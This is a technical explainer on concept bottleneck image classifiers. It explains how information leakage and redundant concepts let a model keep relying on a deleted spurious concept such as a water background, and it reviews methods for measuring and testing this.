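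Debole and colleagues found entangled scores of this kind in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. "Goatee", "no beard" and "smiling" were the most entangled concepts in the models based on CLIP, and "gray hair" and "pale skin" were notably entangled in VLG-CBM. Some overlap between "goatee" and "no beard" is expected, since they exclude each other. "Smiling" is more surprising, and a user trying to delete a facial-hair concept would probably not think to check it.

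Different concept lists can also produce nearly the same accuracy. When Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 write the ImageNet list again, the new model reached 71.89% accuracy, compared with an average of 71.95% for the original list, but the concepts and weights behind individual predictions were often quite different. Accuracy therefore depends little on the particular set of phrases, and a layer refitted after a few are deleted can compensate in many ways.

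In the hybrid version of post-hoc CBM, a residual function $r$ bypasses the concepts by adding a correction computed directly from the backbone's features, so deleting synonyms or making the final layer sparse does not affect it. It is less clear how much information about "water" $r$ carries. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that $r$ mostly changes the bottleneck's prediction when that prediction is wrong. If the concepts already make full use of the background, there is little left for $r$ to add.

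That changes if someone deletes "water" and then refits $r$. The background still predicts the label in the training images, the bottleneck no longer supplies it, and $r$ can use all the features without being restricted to named concepts. In a hybrid model, refitting the residual after a deletion could therefore restore the model's reliance on the background more completely than refitting the final layer. A user can prevent this by dropping $r$, but then loses the accuracy that $r$ recovered.

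## Leakage: what a concept score carries beyond its name

In the beak example, the "hooked beak" score was $0.9b + 0.4w$, where $b$ is the beak and $w$ is the background. The $0.4w$ term is leakage because the true value of "hooked beak" doesn't depend on the water behind the bird.

The formal definition uses mutual information. $I(A;B)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's score for it and $Y$ the label. As Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, explains, researchers distinguish two kinds. A score leaks about the label (task leakage) if

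$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

and it leaks about another concept $j$ (inter-concept leakage) if

$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

Both kinds occur in the beak example. In the earlier set of 100 photographs, 45 of the 50 waterbirds are on water and 45 of the 50 landbirds are on land. Knowing whether a photograph contains water gives 0.53 bits of information about the kind of bird, out of a possible 1 bit. The "water" score was $0.1b + 1.0w$, which is 1.1 for waterbirds on water, −0.9 for waterbirds on land, 0.9 for landbirds on water and −1.1 for landbirds on land. Each group has a different value, so the exact score identifies the kind of bird and gives the full bit, of which the extra 0.47 bits are leakage about the label.

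The "hooked beak" score is 1.3, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.3 for the same groups. Knowing whether a bird really has a hooked beak gives 0.53 bits of information about whether water is present, because most waterbirds in these photographs are on water. The score again gives the full bit, and this time the extra 0.47 bits are leakage about another concept. Noise in real scores would hide some of the difference.

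### Three things that are not leakage

Leakage is easy to confuse with the other ways in which a deletion can fail. One way to tell them apart is to imagine replacing every score with the true value of its concept:

| Phenomenon | Example | With true values in place of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | The "water" score is high for a duck on a lawn | Disappears |
| Redundancy | A user deletes "water" but keeps "a lake", which is present in many of the same photographs | Remains |
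| Ordinary correlation | A real hooked beak makes water more likely, because most waterbirds are on water | Remains |
| Leakage | The "hooked beak" score is positive for every hooked beak, but higher if there is water behind it | Disappears |

A score can leak even when it is always right about its own concept. In the example, "hooked beak" is positive for every waterbird and negative for every landbird, so a test of its faithfulness would find no errors. By contrast, a "water" score with purely random errors is less faithful but carries no extra information. A "water" neuron that responds to ducks is both unfaithful and leaky, because it carries more information about the label than the presence of water does.

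### Why a real number has room for more

A true concept value is a yes or a no, but a concept score is a real number, so it can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) explain how this happens in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. A network that learns to detect a concept learns a boundary between images with the concept and images without it, and its score depends on how far an image lies from that boundary. Two images on the same side get the same answer but different scores, and the difference reflects whatever else about the images puts one further from the boundary.

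*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates leakage with points in a plane. Four clusters are centred at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and their labels are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The concept is true for the upper two clusters, so knowing it doesn't help to predict the label. But the concept score rises with height, so it still separates the four clusters. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicted the label with 85.6% accuracy from the scores and 49.5% from the same scores rounded to yes or no.

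How much of this leaked information a final layer can use depends on the layer's form. A linear layer given only this score would classify at most three of the four clusters correctly, because a single cut-off can't separate alternating labels. Given several scores, it can use more of the information, for example by subtracting one score from another to isolate the background.

### The 2021 demonstrations

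Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used the same kind of knee X-rays as Koh and colleagues. The task was to predict an osteoarthritis severity grade from ten clinical features. They reduced the bottleneck to one feature at a time, expecting the predictions to get much worse, and compared each model with an oracle that received the true value of that feature.

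The models that learned one concept jointly with the label did only slightly worse than a joint model with all ten features. Their errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.42 for the ten-feature model. The oracle, which predicts the grade from one true feature, had errors from 0.59 to 0.80, so the single learned score must have carried other information about the knee.

Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training for the leakage, because it optimizes the concept layer to pass on anything that helps predict the label. When they trained the concept layer first and the final layer afterwards, the errors rose to between 0.56 and 0.76, which they considered similar to the oracle's. But this sequential model still had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten features and the same error for the tenth, so some leakage may have remained.

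Mahinpei and colleagues confirmed that sequential training doesn't prevent leakage. Their task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image and gave no information about whether a digit was odd. They trained the concept layer without the odd-or-even labels, froze it, and trained a second network on its two scores. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

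This result arises because handwritten digits vary most along one direction in pixel space, and an image's position along it predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The "four" score correlated with this position at −0.72 and the "five" score at −0.67, so an image's resemblance to a four carries a good deal of information about which other digit it is.

Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues comes closer to deleting a concept. They generated data from three independent quantities. Each concept was whether one quantity was positive, and the label was whether at least two were. In a jointly trained model with all three concepts, the first two scores predicted the third concept with AUCs of about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Leaving the third concept out of the bottleneck and retraining made the other two scores carry more information about it, and these AUCs rose to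 about 0.75. The retrained model predicted the label with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network that received the true values of the two remaining concepts.

### What carries over when CLIP supplies the scores

In these studies, every training example came with true concept values, supplied by radiologists or by the way the data were made. In a language-generated bottleneck, CLIP replaces these labels and the concept layer isn't trained on class labels, so the training incentive behind the largest effects, including the one in the three-quantity experiment, is missing. Deleting "water" and refitting only the final layer can't add new information about water to the "hooked beak" score.

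The concept scores in Label-free CBM and post-hoc CBM are unbounded real numbers, so they can carry information beyond the named concept, and probably more of it than scores between 0 and 1. Mahinpei and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on a small artificial dataset in which the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 89.5% with scores between 0 and 1, and to 95.9% with unbounded scores.

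Concept scores can also carry information about the label without being trained on it. If the backbone learned to recognise the same bird species, its features already separate them, and every score is a weighted sum of those features. CLIP's scores also depend heavily on the class, so a neuron trained on them as surrogate labels can pick up class information from their errors.

LaBo's concept about the arctic tern's breeding grounds presents a similar case to the experiment without fours and fives. The concept's true value carries no information about the image, so its score must be useful because of something else that CLIP associates with the phrase, such as the look of a tern or a patch of ice.

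Leakage is harder to measure in these models because computing $I(C_i; Y)$ requires the concept's true values, which nobody has labelled.

### Yes-or-no scores

The most direct remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the final layer uses it. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez developed this approach in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) after observing that training the final layer on concept probabilities improves label predictions but makes the concepts less accurate and users' corrections less reliable.

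Rounding concept scores removes leaked information, but it also removes legitimate uncertainty about the concepts. Suppose a bird in a blurred photograph is equally likely to have both a hooked beak and webbed feet or neither. A model that predicts each concept separately gives each a probability of 50%. If it then draws a yes or no for each, half of its draws describe a bird with only one of the two features. Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive model predicts the concepts one after another, using its earlier answers, so a "yes" for the beak makes a "yes" for the feet more likely. This concept predictor is more complicated, and it needs labelled examples to learn which concepts go together.

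Lockhart and colleagues preserve uncertainty in a different way. They run the concept network many times with random neurons switched off, round each result to yes or no, and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. Accuracy on the four clusters stayed at chance (49.7%), as it should. On another dataset, where uncertainty about the concept helped predict the label, accuracy rose from 51.9% with plain rounding to 95.2% with this method.

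In the beak example, rounding turns "hooked beak" into a pure measure of the beak, because the score's sign depends only on the bird. But rounding can also make a leaky score worse. The "seabird" score, $0.6b + 0.8w$, is 1.4 for a waterbird on water, −0.2 for a waterbird on land, 0.2 for a landbird on water and −1.4 for a landbird on land, so its sign depends only on the background. Rounding turns it into a perfect water detector that is still called "seabird" and remains in the model when the user deletes "water".

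With many concepts, even rounded values carry a lot of information about the label. Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by random boundaries in pixel space and used their yes-or-no values to tell odd from even digits. One concept gave 55.8% accuracy and a hundred gave 78.3%. This isn't leakage under the definition above, because the concepts' true values carry the information. A user with hundreds of concepts left after a deletion faces the same problem, called redundancy.

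### A penalty on everything but the concept

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) keep real-valued scores but train them to carry less information. They point out that an ordinary bottleneck requires each score to contain its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. Their Minimal CBM penalizes $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information that the score $Z_j$ of concept $j$ still carries about the image $X$ once the concept's true value $C_j$ is known.

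For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty reduces to the squared distance between an image's score and its target, which is 3 if the image has the concept and −3 if it doesn't. A weight $\gamma$ controls the strength of the penalty. For birds with hooked beaks, "hooked beak" scores of 3.4 over water and 2.6 over land would incur a penalty, while a score of 3 in both cases would not.

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues trained models on some of a dataset's attributes and withheld others that also help predict the label. They then calculated how much the scores reduce uncertainty about a withheld attribute, beyond what the true values of the included concepts reveal. The table gives this reduction as a percentage, along with label accuracy, for an ordinary bottleneck and for the strictest penalty. MPI3D, like Shapes3D, consists of images of simple objects.

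| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strict penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, autoregressive yes-or-no | Accuracy, strict penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0% | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6% | 75.5% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

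The accuracy collapse on the first two datasets comes from removing leakage, not from a defect in the penalty. The included concepts there carry little information about the label, so the ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy came almost entirely from leakage. On CUB, the strict penalty lowers accuracy by about four points and removes a little over a third of the leakage.

The CIFAR-10 result is the most relevant to language-generated bottlenecks because GPT-3 generated the dataset's concepts. Almudévar and colleagues included 64 of Oikarinen and colleagues' 143 attributes and withheld the rest, which resembles deleting 79 concepts before training. The 64 scores still carried information about the withheld attributes, and the penalty barely reduced it. One likely reason is that the model predicted only about 85% of the included concepts correctly, compared with 96% or more on CUB and AwA2.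 Its errors depend on the image, so they can carry information about what else the image contains.

The penalty also needs a value of $C_j$ for every training image. If CLIP supplies these values, a score that follows CLIP's mistakes about water incurs no penalty.

### f-CBM

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, aim at leakage about the label directly. Their f-CBM classifies pairs of an image and a text, such as a news photograph and the article's abstract. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the concept names for the news data. The training targets for the concepts are similarities computed by CLIP for the image and by a sentence encoder for the text, added together. The model learns concepts and labels jointly, with an extra loss for each concept:

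$$\ell_i = \frac{(I_{\text{score}} - I_{\text{target}})^2}{H(Y)^2}$$

Here $I_{\text{score}}$ is the estimated mutual information between the model's score and the label, $I_{\text{target}}$ is the same quantity for the training target, and $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label. Moreau and colleagues estimate mutual information in a way that works with gradient descent. The loss is zero when the score carries exactly as much information about the label as the target does.

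f-CBM also changes the final layer, replacing the single weight for each concept and class with a learned curve that converts the concept's score into a contribution to the class. Moreau and colleagues reason that a linear layer is too rigid, which leads the concept layer to encode extra information to compensate.

On news articles in four categories, the leakage loss reduced average leakage about the label by 73%, from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell from 98.18% to 97.97%. Leakage between concepts also dropped, although the loss has no term for it. Replacing the linear layer with curves reduced leakage about the label by 30% and halved the error in the concept scores.

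Moreau and colleagues then replaced predicted scores with the target values, one concept after another. Only f-CBM kept improving. A model that used a side path during training got worse, which suggests that its scores carried useful information that the corrections erased. A jointly trained version of Label-free CBM hardly changed, and a model whose final layer had learned from the target values improved at first, then got slightly worse.

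On 15 bird species, with the smaller of two CLIP backbones, f-CBM reached 79.3% accuracy with leakage of 0.026, compared with 69.8% and 0.063 for the Label-free version. But the texts were generated from each bird's labelled attributes, so the model could get part of the concept information from the text rather than the image. With the larger backbone, the model trained on target values leaked less than f-CBM (0.025 against 0.045), but its accuracy was 13 points lower.

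The main limitation is that the loss uses CLIP similarity scores as the ground truth, so it removes only the leakage that the model adds to CLIP's own. If CLIP rates "water" higher for ducks on lawns than for sparrows on lawns, $I_{\text{target}}$ already includes this difference, and the loss encourages the model to reproduce it. The comparison with Label-free CBM is also less informative than it looks, because the original design doesn't train its concept layer on the label, which gives label information less opportunity to leak into the concept scores.

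The curves make any remaining leakage easier to use. In the running example, "hooked beak" scores of 1.3 and −0.5 mean water, and 0.5 and −1.3 mean land. A curve that rises and falls can separate these two pairs, which a single weight can't do.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, meaning that the image contains information about the label that the concepts don't ($I(Y; X \mid C) > 0$). Language-generated lists are incomplete too, since the models built on them are still less accurate than ordinary networks. If the scores contain only their concepts, the model can't use the rest of the information to predict the label, and few people will use a classifier that is much less accurate than it could be.

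The proposal is to allow *benign* leakage. Each concept's representation should split into a part for the concept itself, which users can correct, and a residual $R$ for everything else. Two conditions make the leakage benign:

- *Sufficiency.* The residuals carry all the information about the label that the concepts lack: $I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$.
- *Localisation.* What a concept contributes to the label is in its own part, and the other parts don't already supply it.

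Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures how well the model predicts the label after every concept has been set to its true value. This encourages the model to use the named parts for the information the concepts carry about the label, and the residuals for the rest.

The main experiment used only 22 of CUB's usual 112 attributes. A model with 500 additional unnamed neurons, trained with this loss, identified 73.31% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.61% for a bottleneck with almost no leakage. Both detected the 22 concepts about equally well (AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939), and correcting concepts helped the leaky model too.

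The leaky model also appeared to use the concepts in the same way as the low-leakage model. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of their five largest weights for a species, compared with 4.45 for two low-leakage models trained from different random starts. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.01. Results on corrections were similar for CIFAR-10 with 143 concepts from the Label-free CBM procedure.

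This is good evidence against the general claim that leakage makes corrections useless. It also shows how much accuracy a strict bottleneck can lose when its concept list is short.

### When the leaked information is what the user deleted

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage may help a model exploit spurious correlations, but sets the issue aside as a general problem of neural networks. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen and colleagues describe leakage as an instance of shortcut learning. A user who has deleted "water" can't set the issue aside, because the sufficiency condition doesn't distinguish information the concept list happens to lack from information the user removed.

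Let $C$ be the full list, $C_w$ the true value of "water" and $C_{-w}$ the list without it. If the image determines whether there is water, the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(Y; X \mid C_{-w}) = I(Y; X \mid C) + I(Y; C_w \mid C_{-w})$$

The left side is the information the residuals must carry after the deletion, and the first term on the right is what they had to carry before. The difference is the information water adds about the label beyond what the remaining concepts provide. In the 100 photographs, this is 0 bits if the remaining concepts identify the bird with certainty, and 0.53 bits if they carry no information about either the bird or the background. A model trained to be sufficient for the shorter list would therefore bring water back, to the extent that it had been useful, in unnamed neurons, where the user can't delete it by name.

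The accuracy gain on CUB doesn't show what the 500 neurons encode. They could encode the 90 missing attributes, which would be welcome, or the branches and lakes behind the birds. Either would raise accuracy, because the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs. Corrections and weight overlaps don't show what the neurons encode either, because both concern the concepts still on the list.

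Localisation is more useful to someone who wants to delete a concept. If "water" stays on the list during training and the condition holds, the residuals don't contain what water contributes to the label. The user could then set the weights for "water" to zero after training and freeze everything else. However, the evidence that the extra loss produces localisation is indirect, and Espinosa Zarlenga did not test this kind of deletion.

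## How to test whether a deleted concept still affects predictions

The final-layer weights can't show whether a classifier still responds to the background after a user deletes "water", because the background may still affect the prediction through the scores of other concepts. The most direct test is to change the background behind a bird and see whether the prediction changes. Other tests are easier to run on ordinary photographs, but they establish less.

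### The same bird on two backgrounds

The tester needs two images that show the same bird, one on land and one on water. Let $\Delta s_c$ be the difference between their scores on concept $c$. The difference in the class score is then

$$\Delta z = \sum_c w_c\, \Delta s_c$$

so the test shows both how much the background matters and which concepts carry its influence. In the beak example, moving a bird from land to water changes the background $w$ from −1 to 1, which raises "hooked beak" by 0.8, "seabird" by 1.6 and "water" by 2.0. The table multiplies these changes by the weights of five final layers.

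| Final layer | Through "hooked beak" | Through "seabird" | Through "water" | Change in class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| "Water" deleted, rest frozen | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| "Water" deleted, original score rebuilt | −0.47 | 3.67 | 0 | 3.2 |
| "Water" deleted, beak isolated | 1.33 | −1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| "Water" kept with a corrective weight | 0.4 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0 |

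With the rest of the layer frozen, deletion removes 2.0 of the 3.2. Two thirds of what remains comes through "seabird", so the user should check that concept next. In the last two rows, the scores still respond to the background, but their contributions cancel, so the predictions don't depend on it. A tester who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that they do.

Counting how many predictions change is a less sensitive test, because a score can change without crossing zero. With "water" deleted and the rest frozen, the waterbird scores 1.35 on a water background and 0.15 on land. The classifier is right both times, but a waterbird with a less typical beak could easily score below zero on land.

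The hard part is getting the pairs. The birds in Waterbirds are pasted onto their backgrounds, so a tester can paste the same bird onto two different backgrounds. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, did the same with artificial sentences. Their classifier had to detect number words, and they made the sentences with number words longer, so length was a spurious concept. They then changed the length and measured how much the predicted probability changed. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, generate pictures of robots from known body parts. Their 7,680 robots cover every combination of the parts, so a tester can pick two that differ only in, say, head shape.

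In photographs, it is harder to change only the kind of background, because a lake and a field also differ in light, horizon and vegetation, and a pasted bird may have visible edges. Placing the bird on two different lakes shows how much the class score changes when the kind of background stays the same. If the score changes by 0.3 between the lakes and by 1.2 between a lake and a field, most of the 1.2 is probably due to the kind of background.

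Without composites, a tester can pair different photographs that are otherwise similar. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), for example, takes equally many images with each of two values of a concept and finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance between their embeddings. This is of limited help for the bottlenecks discussed here. Their scores are linear in the backbone's features, so if the tester pairs images by those features, the average change over all pairs is the average score of one set minus that of the other, however the images are paired. If the photographs with water contain more ducks, the ducks will still affect the result, so the tester first has to choose two sets with the same mix of birds.

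Image generators can also remove a concept from a photograph, but the measured effect depends on which images are used to define the concept. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026), removing a concept this way changed its measured importance by 0.031 on average when real images defined the concept, but by 0.013 to 0.016 when generated images did.

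### Reading "water" from the remaining scores

A probe is a small classifier that predicts an attribute from a model's internal values. After deleting "water", a tester can train a probe on the remaining concept scores to predict whether a photograph contains water. The photographs must have known backgrounds, but they don't need to be paired.

In the beak example, the probe would always be right, because "hooked beak" and "seabird" together determine $w$. It would be equally accurate whether the final layer rebuilds the original class score and depends heavily on the background, or isolates the beak and doesn't depend on the background at all. The probe therefore shows that $w$ can be decoded from the scores, but not whether the final layer uses it.

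A probe can also reach high accuracy because the kind of bird correlates with the background. In the set of 100 photographs in which 90 birds are on their usual background, a score that measured only the kind of bird would predict water with 90% accuracy, so the right baseline is 90%, not 50%. One remedy is to train and test the probe only on waterbirds, half on water and half on land, so that the kind of bird can't predict the background.

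Kumar and colleagues found a deeper problem. Even if some features identify a concept perfectly, a probe may also rely on features of something else. Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which choose the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. The following invented photographs have one feature for the background and one for the bird:

| Photograph | Background feature | Bird feature | Distance, background only | Distance, both features |
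|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Landbird on water | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Waterbird on land | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

A probe that uses only the background feature separates water from land without error, but the nearest points are only 1 away from its boundary. A probe that weights both features equally also makes no errors and keeps every point at least 1.41 away, so training favors it. This probe uses the bird feature because the bird matches the background in the two photographs nearest the boundary. The lemma requires this match only at the nearest points.

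Such a probe also works poorly for removing a concept. Null-space projection, the method Kumar and colleagues examined, trains a linear probe, deletes the probe's direction from the features, and repeats. In the example, deleting the direction that weights both features equally would move the waterbird on water and the landbird on land to the same point, so no classifier could tell them apart.

Repeated projection was tested on text classifiers that didn't use the concept in the first place, so a good method should have left them unchanged. In the MultiNLI test, the classifier had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Repeated projection reduced this classifier to random guessing whenever the concept and the label were correlated. Stopping early could be worse. On artificial sentences where the concept, sentence length, agreed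 with the label 80% of the time, the classifier relied more on length when its accuracy began to fall than it had before the removal.

These results undermine amnesic probing, a test that takes a drop in accuracy after such a removal as evidence that the model used the concept. Kumar and colleagues' classifiers lost accuracy even though they hadn't used the concept. Zeroing the weights of "water" doesn't involve a probe, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but the inference fails for a similar reason. If the "water" score also contains information about the bird, zeroing its weights will lower accuracy even if the background never affected the predictions.

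Enouen and Galhotra use a simpler test, checking whether any of a model's top five concepts correlates strongly with the spurious attribute. This is quick and identifies the suspect concepts, but it misses combinations of concept scores and the many concepts with small weights further down the list.

### Deleting more and more concepts

A removal curve shows how accuracy changes as a tester deletes one concept after another. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) proposed it as a measure of leakage in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*. They train a model with all its concepts, rank the concepts by importance and remove them one by one, starting with the most important, without retraining. They reason that accuracy should fall quickly if the model truly depends on the top-ranked concepts.

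The paper that introduced SupCBM used a linear model with random concepts as a baseline. After the top 10% of its concepts were removed, this model still had about 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and about 90% on Flowers, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. Random guessing would give about 1% on either. The information was evidently spread over so many scores that much of it remained after the most important ones were removed. LaBo's accuracy fell faster than the random model's, and SupCBM's fell fastest.

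The curve mainly measures how widely the evidence is spread across concepts, though. Suppose the right class leads by 2.0 in two classifiers with 20 concepts each. In one, every concept contributes 0.1, so removing the top two leaves a lead of 1.8. In the other, two concepts contribute 1.2 each and the rest contribute −0.4 in total, so removing the top two reverses the prediction. Neither curve shows whether the concept scores measure what the concepts' names suggest. For example, a model with 20 accurate concepts for parts of a bird could have the flatter curve.

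A steep curve can also result from leakage. SupCBM labels each training image only with concepts assigned to its class, and it also trains the concept layer on the class label. Its concept scores may therefore encode the class, as De Santis and colleagues found for VLG-CBM. Removing the few scores that do so would produce the same steep curve that Sun and colleagues interpret as a good sign.

To study one deleted concept, it makes more sense to remove its possible substitutes as well and repeat the paired test. In the beak example, deleting "water" lowers the change between backgrounds from 3.2 to 1.2, and also deleting "seabird" lowers it to 0.4. The user can also see how much each deletion weakens the beak signal, whose weight falls from 0.85 to 0.75 and then to 0.45.

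### Leakage scores

The LEAK score of Debole and colleagues compares what concept scores reveal about the label with what the true values of the same concepts reveal. For $k$ concepts, the calculation is as follows:

1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts, and another to predict it from the model's scores for them.
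3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 score from the second's to get $\text{gap}_\ell$, and count a negative gap as zero.
4. Repeat for every $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, average the gaps and divide by the largest value the average could have.

$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{k \cdot Z} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max(\text{gap}_\ell, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$$

With three concepts, the true values might give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the model's scores might give 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.133, and $Z$ is 0.333, so LEAK is 0.4. Starting with the weakest concepts makes leakage easier to see, because concepts barely related to the label shouldn't predict it well.

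Debole and colleagues calculated LEAK for three tasks: detecting a red pill shape in Shapes3d, predicting a celebrity's gender in CelebA and identifying a bird's species in CUB.

| Model | Source of concept labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBM | People | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
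| Simple baseline | LLaVA | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

On the first two datasets, most of the models trained with labels from foundation models leak more than the original CBM. A low leakage score can also result from poor prediction. VLG-CBM scores 0.06 on Shapes3d, but it hardly predicts the label (its F1 is 0.52 on a yes-or-no task), so it had little information to leak.

The near-zero LEAK values on CUB don't show that the scores are free of extra information either. If every bird of a species has the same attribute labels, as in the majority-voted version of the dataset, the true values together almost determine the species, so the scores can't predict it much better. A second measure in the same experiment, disentanglement, is 1 if each score helps to predict only one true concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. On CUB, it was 0.75 for the original CBM and 0.19 for Label-free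 CBM. Information about a deleted concept could therefore remain in many of the Label-free model's other scores, despite its LEAK of 0.01.

Makonnen and colleagues, in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the scores $\hat{c}$ add about the label $y$ once the true concepts $c$ are known:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

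They estimate the leakage with two classifiers, one trained on the true concepts and the other on the true concepts and the scores together. Each classifier's average negative log-probability for the correct label estimates the uncertainty left about the label, and the leakage is the first average minus the second. With "water" as the only concept in the 100 photographs, the averages are 0.47 bits and 0, so the leakage is 0.47 bits, as before.

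The estimate depends on how accurate the classifiers' probabilities are. If the second classifier were still right 90% of the time but gave its predictions 99% probability, it would appear to leave 0.68 bits of uncertainty, and the leakage estimate would be −0.21 bits, even though true leakage cannot be negative. Makonnen and colleagues recalibrated their classifiers' probabilities and still got some negative estimates. On artificial data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell as they should. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable classifier, and random forests were the least. The measure has not yet been shown to work on real images.

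Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, separately score leakage about the label and leakage about other concepts. They report that these scores predict better than earlier measures how models respond when people correct concept values. That result may not carry over to deleting a concept for all images, which is a different intervention.

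All these measures need true concept values, and most of them measure what the scores leak about the label. To study a deletion, a tester can replace the label with the deleted concept and measure what the remaining scores leak about that concept. Like a probe, this shows what information the scores contain, but not whether or how the final layer uses it.

### Why worst-group accuracy doesn't settle the matter

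Worst-group accuracy is the usual measure of success, and it matters to anyone who will use the classifier. But it can rise even if the classifier relies on the background as much as before. Here are invented class scores for ten photographs, where a positive score means the classifier predicts waterbird. The user deletes a concept that is unrelated to water and that had lowered every score by 0.5.

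| Group | Scores before | Correct | Scores after | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | −0.9, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0.3 | 20% | −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 | 60% |
| Landbirds on water | −1.5, −1.2, −0.9, −0.8, 0.2 | 80% | −1.0, −0.7, −0.4, −0.3, 0.7 | 80% |

If the other two groups do better than these, worst-group accuracy rises from 20% to 60%. However, the deletion has only shifted the balance between the classes. Moving any of these birds to another background would change its class score by the same amount as before.

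Worst-group accuracy can also fall when a deletion works. Suppose a classifier gets 60% of its worst group right, and deleting "water" leaves only a concept that correctly identifies 55% of the birds in every group. Predictions no longer depend on the background, but worst-group accuracy falls to 55% because the "water" score also contained useful evidence about the bird.

Kumar and colleagues propose a score that allows for lost evidence. It divides the accuracy on the minority groups, in which the concept and label disagree, by that of a clean classifier that doesn't use the concept:

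$$\psi = \left|1 - \frac{\text{Acc}(\text{minority})}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(\text{minority})}\right|$$

Kumar and colleagues train the clean classifier on examples that all have the same value of the concept, such as birds on land. If a clean classifier built from the same remaining concepts also reached 55%, the score would be 0, correctly indicating no reliance on the background. On the artificial sentences, where they could also edit the input, the score correlated at 0.83 with the measured effect of changing the length.

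The score doesn't correct for a shift in balance. In the table, accuracy on the two minority groups combined rises from 50% to 70%. If a clean classifier got 80% correct, the score would improve from 0.375 to 0.125, even though the effect of the background is unchanged.

### Controls

Deleting almost any concept can shift the balance between classes, so a tester should also delete concepts at random, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did in their user study. The random deletions should match the real one in the number of concepts, the classes affected, the typical size of the contributions and any renormalising or refitting. Suppose deleting "water" raises worst-group accuracy from 60% to 70%, but a hundred random deletions give accuracies from 55% to 72%. The gain is then no evidence that "water" was the right concept to delete. If the same deletion lowers the average change between backgrounds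 from 3.2 to 1.2, and no random deletion lowers it below 2.7, that is strong evidence that "water" was the right choice.

A user can also compare the model after a deletion with a bottleneck of the same size built from random words or random vectors. If the random bottleneck is as accurate, the model's high accuracy is no evidence that the remaining concepts, such as beaks and feet, are enough to recognise the birds. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), an ordinary bottleneck with 64 random concepts reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

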